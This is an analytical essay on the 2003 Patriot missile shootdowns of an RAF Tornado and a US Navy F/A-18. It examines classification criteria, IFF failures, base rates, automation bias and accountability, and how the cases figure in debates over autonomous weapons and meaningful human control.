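# The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the debate over autonomous weapons and human control

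## The two shootdowns and the debate that took them up

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft: a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala, Iraq. Three airmen died. Soldiers use the term fratricide for mistakenly firing on or killing their own side or its allies. In each case Patriot's software had reported an enemy missile, and the soldiers in charge accepted the report. Writers on autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets on their own, have since used the two losses as evidence of what can happen when people supervise a machine that picks out targets.

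### Patriot and its task in Iraq

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a van and a number of launchers. The radar follows objects in the sky, and the software keeps a track of each one, which is a running record of its position and movement. The software also classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or as one of several kinds of missile. The batteries report to a battalion headquarters, which can direct their fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the Army brought the system into service in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft. Since the 1991 Gulf War, the Army has used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets along an arc. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who operate it.

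*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In both modes an operator can abort the missile in flight. Automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile leaves little time for a human decision and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. The Army's initial guidance to units was not to use automatic mode, but crews then used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles. By Hawley's account, the Army came out of that war with more confidence in the mode than the evidence supported.

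According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's task in 2003 was to defend against ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Both shootdowns therefore began when the crews took something on the screen for a missile.

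The main safeguard against such a mistake was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or an aircraft sends a radio challenge and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes five IFF modes, including Mode 1, which is unencrypted and which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is also silent.

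### The two losses

The Tornado was the second of a pair on its way back from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, with a pilot and a navigator on board. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile struck. The time was 2348 on 22 March by the clock the investigators used and 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts differ on the date. (Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives 24 March, which fits neither clock.)

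The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They challenged the track by IFF, got no reply, and launched in self-defence. Scharre notes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so the shot needed a person's approval. The RAF Board of Inquiry later concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew did not know about.

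The British Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that its crew were working largely on their own. The word does not refer to machine autonomy here. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

A day after the Tornado was shot down, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile destroyed the radar but killed nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile site.

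The second shootdown came on 2 April. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying an F/A-18C near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. According to an early CBS News report, *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, he was on a bombing run, while US Central Command, which ran the war, later described two F/A-18s returning to their carrier. The local date was again a day later; a user-contributed record, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, lists the time of the loss as 12:45 a.m.

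There are two accounts of what happened on the ground. The first comes from Central Command's summary of its investigation, which The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and the operators grew more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

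Hawley gives a different account in his 2017 essay. In his version, the track was false, with no aircraft or other object behind it, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. An order to bring the launchers to ready then set off an automatic launch, and the Patriot missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found White's F/A-18. In all versions, the operators believed they faced a ballistic missile. The versions differ on whether the software mislabelled an aircraft or reported an object that was not there, which matters a good deal for any lesson about target classification.

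After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign.

### Counting the engagements

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Some later accounts are less precise, including Hawley's own 2017 essay, which refers loosely to 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was firing at an anti-radiation missile.

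In a 2018 book, Scharre gives a higher figure of 25%, counting three fratricides in 12 engagements involving Patriot. The extra case is the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar. That was fratricide, but the Patriot unit was attacked and did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot's own shots went to the wrong target. Even that figure rests on so few events that one fewer shootdown would have made it 10%.

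The error rate is much lower when measured against all friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 U.S. and allied Patriot fire units had millions of chances to observe one of these aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Both rates are correct, and they differ because real targets were rare. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a system that errs once in 20,500 flights will still produce two false targets for every nine real ones. A crew that saw a missile on its screen therefore had more reason to doubt it than the system's low error rate would suggest.

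The Board still judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board declared eight of those engagements successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The missiles caused no damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

### The public record

The fullest public account of either event is the British summary of May 2004, which covers only the Tornado. The RAF Board had the aircraft's wreckage and data recorder, as well as statements from British and American witnesses. It named eight contributory factors, several concerning Patriot's software, rules and training, and others concerning the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft and the instructions to aircrew.

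Central Command's finding on the Tornado, published the same month, was much narrower. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. Its summary on the F/A-18 followed in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, and again announced no punishment. The Washington Post pointed out that the summary did not explain how operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile.

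The Defense Science Board examined the system as a whole. In its January 2005 summary, it blamed the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, the weak exchange of information between air defence systems, and a way of operating Patriot that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. It also cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed.

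The remaining source is the Army Research Laboratory. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked it to study the human side of the shootdowns. Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the official boards of inquiry, interviewed experts and watched Patriot crews train. They published a report on automation and supervisory control in 2005, two more on design and training in 2006, and Hawley's retrospective in 2007. Vane wanted them to explain how his branch of the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than dissect the incidents again. The laboratory's work is therefore stronger on training, habits and design than on what each operator saw and did.

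The full US inquiries are classified, both the Army boards' reports and the Defense Science Board's final report. Some phrases from the Army boards' reports are public because Hawley quotes them. Having worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, he knows the system better than almost anyone else who has written about it. He also has a stake in the explanation, because he warned the Army about automated command and control in a 1992 paper and regards the shootdowns as the outcome he had expected.

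### The debate over autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The latest round ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 states backed the move and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

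Much of the debate is about what people should still do when a weapon can find its own targets. Many participants call for "meaningful human control", the idea that people should have real and informed control over the use of force. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the phrase contentious because it depends on what one means by "meaningful" and by "control". The US policy directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that US officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive, since it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input.

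Whether Patriot is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. Scharre describes a human as "in the loop" if the machine waits for the human's approval, "on the loop" if the human watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the human cannot intervene in time. Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist, and he used Patriot to show how even a supervised system can fail. Hawley, however, counts Patriot among the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

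Scharre's 2016 report did much to bring the case into this debate. He wrote it at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and presented the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex and tightly connected systems eventually produce. The think tank published Hawley's essay in 2017 with a preface by Scharre, who retold the story for general readers in his 2018 book. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) then brought the case into the discussion of nuclear weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that opposes autonomous weapons, hosts Scharre's report on its website, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, includes White's death. The worry about excessive trust has also entered diplomacy, where the CCW's expert group treats it as a central concern,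 according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (April 2026).

The works in this literature are less independent of each other than their number suggests. Scharre thanked Hawley for comments on the 2016 report and drew on Hawley's work for its account of the crews. The Army investigators' remark about "trusting the system without question" appears in Hawley's 2007 study, Scharre's report and the 2019 paper on nuclear weapons, which makes the finding better known but adds no evidence for it.

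Three general claims have come out of the case. The first is that automated classification is brittle, meaning it handles the situations its designers planned for but can fail badly in others. The second is that operators trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The third is that a human at the console may control very little, even when the rules leave the decision to fire to that person.

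## How the system labelled friendly aircraft as missiles

The claim that automated classification is brittle depends on what Patriot's software did with two friendly jets. The evidence is much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18, because the RAF Board of Inquiry identified which criteria the Tornado had met, while nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of the F/A-18's last minutes.

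### The Tornado's descent

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar it is homing on, and an aircraft coming in to land near that radar follows a similar path. The Ministry of Defence said the criteria in the Patriot computer were "very broad" because they reflected the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

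The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent into Ali Al Salem. It was also not responding to IFF interrogation, which was consistent with a missile. The software therefore classified the track as an anti-radiation missile and displayed the matching symbol. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

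The Tornado's failure to answer the crew's IFF challenge was weaker evidence than it seemed. A missing reply was already one of the grounds for the missile label, so the challenge largely repeated a test the Tornado had failed, and the aircraft failed again for the same reason.

The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have excluded flight paths that no known Iraqi missile could follow, but might have missed a weapon that Iraq had acquired in secret. The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

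| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They were generic and very broad. |
| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence. |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | Training covered generic threats and neglected Iraq's own weapons and false alarms. |
| Autonomous battery operation | The crew lacked a wide picture of the airspace. |
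| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. |
| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading. |

"Autonomous battery operation" refers to the battery's isolation from its headquarters, not to machine autonomy. The board thought that a crew with a better view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Kelsey Atherton's Brookings article on autonomous machines, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, lists "autonomous operation of Patriot missile batteries" among the causes without explaining the term.

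Atherton also judges that automation was probably enough on its own to cause the shootdown, although other systems might have prevented it. The board's findings do not support the claim that automation was enough, because the software would not have classified a Tornado with a working Mode 4 transponder as a missile.

### What failed in the IFF

Scharre wrote in his 2018 book that the Tornado was not sending an IFF signal, and that Patriot could not have read one anyway because nobody had loaded the codes into its computers. The second claim is wrong for Mode 4, the mode that mattered most. The board found that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement and that only the Mode 1 codes were missing. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

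Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the first news to reach one battery was a rumour that the two dead aircrew were at fault. Press accounts said they had not switched the IFF on. The board ruled this out, finding that the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times and had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident.

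Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. A British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. But there is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF challenge during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, which the cockpit would not necessarily have shown. If that failure disabled every mode, the missing Mode 1 codes made no difference that night. The board still counted them as a contributory factor because their absence made an accident more likely.

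### Two accounts of the F/A-18

Sources disagree about what Patriot's radar detected on 2 April. In one account, given in Central Command's summary and the Army Research Laboratory's reports, the software mistook White's jet itself for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board also describes an aircraft classified as an attacking ballistic missile.

Larry Lewis gives the most detailed account in a report for CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies US military operations. Two F/A-18s were flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 early warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. It then misclassified one of the jets as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot during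 its inquiry, so his account and the Board's are not fully independent.

Hawley gives the other account, in which interference created a false track. Scharre suggests in his book that the interference came from another Patriot radar nearby. The batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of in their usual wide pattern, which may have made their radars overlap. According to Scharre, White's jet appeared separately on the radar as an aircraft until the missiles chasing the false track hit it.

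In April 2004 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had criticised Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, proposed that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft would produce false ballistic missile trajectories, as Jeffrey Ding (2024) summarises it in *Machine Failing*. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to reach an object and return. Suppose a pulse from a neighbouring radar arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo and is processed as the radar's own echo. Radio waves travel 30 km in that time, and the radar halves the path to get the distance, so a false object appears about 15 km beyond the aircraft. If the delay then grew by a hundredth of a millisecond every second, the false object would seem to recede at 1.5 km per second, far faster than an F/A-18 can fly.

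These numbers illustrate the principle and are not measurements from the night. Postol inferred the mechanism, and in the title of his paper he calls it "an informed guess". It would explain how the system could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which the first account does not. It might also make the two accounts easier to reconcile. A false track of this kind begins with the echo of a real aircraft, and if that aircraft was White's, it would be less of a coincidence that the missiles hit his jet.

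Riggs supplies evidence for both sides, much of it from unnamed Army sources. He had travelled with the battalion that later shot White down, and before the invasion he saw false missile tracks appear on its screens. Soldiers told him they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait. He was also in the command post when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot. The soldiers said they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18, so aircraft could evidently appear as ballistic missiles too.

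According to Riggs's sources, the battalion's screen that night showed one missile track and one unknown target, which would fit the first account, since there were two jets. A battery about 100 miles to the south then saw the surviving F/A-18 change from an unknown target into another ballistic missile, and its officers held their fire while they examined the flight data. But elsewhere in the same article, Riggs reports both that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and that it appeared as a ballistic missile, and neither matches the British finding. His sources are better evidence that the displays were unreliable than of exactly what they showed.

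The records that might have settled how the system labelled friendly aircraft as missiles do not seem to exist. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, and that soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and spares were scarce.

The difference matters for the brittleness claim. If Patriot mislabelled the jet, its classification failed. But if interference created a track that moved like a missile, Patriot may have correctly classified false data, and better criteria would not necessarily have saved White.

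### How many missile symbols were false

Because friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, even a small error rate could make a large share of the missile symbols false. In a hypothetical case where the software generated one false missile track for every 10,000 sorties, 41,000 sorties would have produced about four false tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been false.

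The same software would have looked much better in the war its designers had in mind. In an attack with 900 missiles, four false tracks would be fewer than one in 200 of the tracks labelled as missiles. The criteria and the error rate would be the same in both wars, but a missile symbol would be much more likely to mark a real missile.

The true rate in Iraq was apparently much higher than one in 10,000. Riggs mentions hundreds of false missile tracks but does not say over what period. If there were 200 during the campaign, only about 4% of the missile symbols were real. The day after White's death, one battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and its officers did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Crews must have disregarded most false tracks, although they accepted the label in the two fatal cases.

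### Whether brittleness is the right word

Hawley's argument that Patriot was brittle begins with the origin of its automatic mode. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that the company had adapted the mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when the country would accept almost any risk. It would do so at the edge of space, where little else could be mistaken for a warhead. The computer largely ran the battle once someone had authorised it to begin.

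Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984. The studies supported the view that its algorithms were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft. He argues that the Army never fully understood how much the change of setting mattered.

The logic from Safeguard governed how the automatic mode conducted an engagement, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode. The system mislabelled the Tornado because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, as people had chosen to cover every such weapon in the world. Safeguard is more relevant to the F/A-18, where the launch was automatic, but it does not explain the false label in that case either.

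Much of what went wrong in 2003 was already known, whereas "brittleness" also suggests that a system has met something its designers did not expect. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Scharre writes, in a passage quoted by Ding, that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Hawley also recalls similar incidents in tests after the 1991 war.

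The false ballistic missile tracks had also appeared before the invasion. Riggs quotes an internal Army briefing, which Fort Bliss had posted on its website by mistake, saying that a Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced them. The Army did not tell the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the briefing concluded that doing so could have reduced the problem. The soldiers who shot down White knew about the problem anyway, because they had seen false tracks on their own screens and had sent daily reports about them to higher command. The pilots were not told, and White's father said that the only warning his son's squadron received was the news of the Tornado shootdown.

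The word "brittle" therefore fairly describes how the software behaved when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, but it does little to explain why the Army took such software to war.

### Why known faults persisted

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for that explanation in how the US military buys software. The usual method is called the "waterfall" because work flows in one direction, from requirements to design, testing and use. Soldiers try the system only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because it produces confusing displays and controls, leaves some weaknesses undiscovered, and makes known ones hard to fix.

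An earlier Patriot failure shows the last of these. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

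Ding contrasts his explanation with two older ones. Normal accident theory, which Scharre and Hawley apply to Patriot, focuses on combinations of events that nobody could foresee. Ding accepts that this fits the false track in the F/A-18 case but argues that it does not fit the Tornado case, where the weaknesses were already known. According to the rival theory, some organisations avoid accidents through experienced staff and constant attention to small failures. Ding replies that even an expert crew would have had little time or information with which to overrule Patriot's classification. He argues that soldiers' experience would have been more useful years earlier, when engineers were designing the software.

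Ding's argument about the classification criteria is convincing. Involving soldiers early in the design process might well have revealed the need to adjust the criteria to the enemy at hand. His argument is weaker on IFF, which he treats as central to the case. He presents the Defense Science Board's criticism as a verdict on technology developed by Raytheon, but the Board was criticising Mode 4 as a whole and said that the identification problem went beyond Patriot. In the Tornado's case, the fault was on board a British aircraft. Software procurement also does not explain why the Army failed to circulate the warning from Jordan. That was a failure to learn from a near miss, which the theory of reliable organisations would lead one to look for.

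Ding's positive example is also quite different from air defence, because it involves a scheduling tool, which does not have to tell a jet from a missile in one minute. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force planned flights with software built by Kessel Run, its own software factory. Kessel Run's developers worked closely with users and repaired the system within 12 hours when it became overloaded. This shows that developers can fix software under pressure when they get quick feedback.

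### From written rules to machine learning

Recent writers use the shootdowns to warn about systems that learn to recognise targets from examples. Atherton says Patriot's mistakes illustrate how hard it is to obtain accurate training data, since a battlefield will always be more varied than the data engineers use to build and test a system. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that errors once found in engineering can now be hidden in training data and in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Ding makes the more modest claim that military AI, whatever else is new about it, will still be software bought by the same institutions.

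The comparison between Patriot and a trained model holds best for the mismatch between design and use. Patriot's criteria suited conditions with many possible missiles and failed over an airfield full of returning jets. A model trained on the wrong mix of targets can fail in much the same way. Both also face the base-rate problem. Ruzic imagines a model that labels a convoy hostile with 92% confidence. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft labelled an object a missile with the same confidence, and that the 92% was accurate for that mix. In 2003, when there were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile, the same evidence would mean only about a one in 400 chance that the object was a missile.

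Shared software could already spread a mistake between Patriot batteries in 2003. The missing Mode 1 codes were a local problem, but the British board said the criteria for identifying missiles were generic and programmed into the Patriot computer, which suggests that other batteries had them too. Several batteries also reportedly tracked the same false missile before White's death. Ruzic therefore draws too sharp a contrast when he writes that the 2003 failure lay in a single battery's identification system, whereas an AI model would repeat its error wherever it was installed.

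The analogy with neural networks is weakest on how people find and repair the fault. People wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so the RAF board could identify the rule that the Tornado had satisfied and recommend a narrower one. A neural network learns its criteria from data and usually has no single rule to find, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others. Interference between radars is a separate problem, because it corrupts the data before either kind of software can classify it.

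In a Small Wars Journal article, Ruzic recommends independent test teams with the power to block a system's deployment, and permanent logs of what its sensors and software recorded. Both would have been useful in 2003. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault was still present during the war. With working recorders in White's battalion, investigators might have been able to establish whether the software had mislabelled his jet or followed a track that matched no real object.

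## Whether the operators trusted the machine too much

In chapter 9 of *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argues that Patriot did not break down in either shootdown. He says the crews were nominally in charge but acted on a wrong report without questioning it. He thinks they lacked the kind of doubt shown by Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 saw a warning of five incoming American nuclear missiles and reported a false alarm. Petrov distrusted the new warning system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

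Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine. The crews had no other way to see a missile coming at night, so relying on the machine was not in itself automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two common forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine did not alert them. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. Whether the 2003 crews showed automation bias therefore depends on what else they knew and had time to check.

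### Where the diagnosis came from

When Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help in 2004, he already suspected that the crews trusted the system too much. Hawley recalls him complaining of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team drew on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training, which are better evidence of how such trust could arise than of whether it caused both shootdowns.

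In Hawley's account, the problem began when engineers automated much of the air battle and left the operators to deal with whatever the software could not handle. Nobody worked out what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not change its training or procedures to account for this. It assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would make up for the software's mistakes.

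Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged units to trust it more. According to the Army's inquiry, they came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. Because the Army also tested them on those routines, crews and commanders thought they were ready for combat. The Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts in the batteries and at battalion headquarters, and it had reduced their training after the 1991 war.

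Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. They did what the Army had trained them to do, and the causes went back to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The automation bias he writes about was something the Army produced in its crews, though a reader who knows the case only through the comparison with Petrov could easily mistake it for a personal failing.

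A later test supports what Hawley says about training. In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software, written partly to fix problems found in the Iraq war. The soldiers completed their training events but missed their performance targets, and in the test they still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. But the test does not isolate the effect of trust, because the crews also had to cope with lost tracks and broken network connections.

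### What the Tornado crew could have known

The crew that shot down the Tornado tried to verify the missile symbol before firing. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply, and according to Scharre they also asked other units about it by radio. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry said about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 study gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles, which this crew did not think they were facing. The British figure is probably better because the investigators had statements from witnesses on both sides.

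The crew might have been able to weigh conflicting evidence in a minute, but they seem to have had almost no such evidence. The Tornado's IFF was not responding, the battery had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters, and the Army had not taught crews that Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The best reason for doubt was that friendly jets were common and Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were at most rare, but the crew's training had neglected the weapons Iraq actually had.

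Petrov had reason to doubt his warning, because five missiles did not look like the attack he expected, but a single missile flying straight at a radar is just what an attack on a Patriot battery would look like. The Patriot crew also believed that the missile was about to hit them, whereas Petrov's job was to report an attack. The crew's decision was closer to reasonable reliance on poor information than to automation bias. The Army trusted the system too much when it sent crews to war without telling them about a fault it knew of.

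### What the F/A-18's operators could have known

The case for automation bias is stronger in the second shootdown, because evidence against the missile label was available. An E-3 early warning aircraft had reported the two jets as friendly. Lewis writes in his report for CNA that the Patriot operator had not been monitoring the available information, including information that the jets were friendly. The operator also did not examine the track data before ordering the firing units to switch to operate mode, an order that led to the automatic launch.

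Riggs confirms that nobody checked the data, but his unnamed Army sources say there was not enough time. An operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. By Riggs's account, the Patriot missiles were leaving their launchers before anyone could press it.

The soldiers also had more reason to believe this track than the false ones they had seen before. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the object. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo Battery, the unit that fired. Before the invasion, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area.

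The Washington Post reported that Central Command found matching reports from two batteries had made everyone more confident. How much more confident they should have been depends on whether a single cause could produce the same false track at both batteries. Suppose the displays showed nine real missiles and 200 false ones over the campaign, so that about 4% of the missile symbols were real. If a second battery picked up every real missile but only one in 100 of the false ones, there would be nine real tracks for every two false ones on both screens, and a track on both would have about an 82% chance of being real. But if whatever caused a false track always put it on both screens, a second report would leave the chance at about 4%.

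The figures are hypothetical, but the two batteries used the same kind of system and may have suffered from the same interference. The E-3 was a separate source, but its report was the one that did not reach whoever made the decision.

The soldiers did not trust Patriot without question, either. Before the invasion, Riggs watched them struggle to tell false missile tracks from real ones. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. After another battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in the control station told Riggs he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. These crews had learned to doubt some symbols, but the one that appeared on 2 April lacked the signs they had learned to look for.

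Their commanders also became more cautious after the Tornado was shot down. Hawley writes that units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system could fire. In his account, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire at once. If so, his main mistake was about what the order would do, and more scepticism about the missile symbol might have helped only if it had stopped him from preparing to fire.

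### Crews that held their fire

Riggs's sources describe two occasions on which Patriot crews did question the system. On one of them, the night White died, Alpha Battery held its fire despite orders to launch when the other F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time to examine the flight data because they were further to the rear.

The next day Echo Battery, which had fired the night before, held its fire when its system showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with battalion headquarters and, according to Riggs, had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers did not trust the system. The Air Force withdrew that authority after the second shootdown, so the order may not have reached Echo yet, or one of the accounts is wrong. Like Petrov, the officers faced an implausibly large attack. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at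 the areas Patriot defended in the entire campaign.

These crews belonged to the same branch of the Army and had the same kind of equipment as the crews that fired, so a culture of trust cannot by itself explain the shootdowns. Alpha's officers had time to look at the data, while Echo's had just learned how convincing a false missile could be. Two cases from unnamed sources are not enough to show whether time or experience mattered more, and holding fire is the right decision only if the missile is not real.

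For the experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and nobody was in danger, so the results do not predict what a Patriot crew would do, but they fit Hawley's worry about soldiers who know a system's routines but not how it fails.

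### Who should take the blame

Hawley writes that an Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the battalion's tactical director, who had given the order about the launchers. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch for him to stop the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

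Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. This does not necessarily contradict Hawley, because a commander can reject a punishment that a board recommends. General John Abizaid, who led the command, had asked for a review of the findings, and his spokeswoman told The Washington Post that she did not know its outcome. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished.

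Whether the board was right depends on what the director could see in the seconds after launch. Lewis's account partly supports the board, since the friendly identification was available. But it suggests that the decisive failure came earlier, when nobody connected the E-3's report with Patriot's own track. Punishing one officer for not stopping the missiles would not have fixed that earlier failure.

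### Patriot and Aegis

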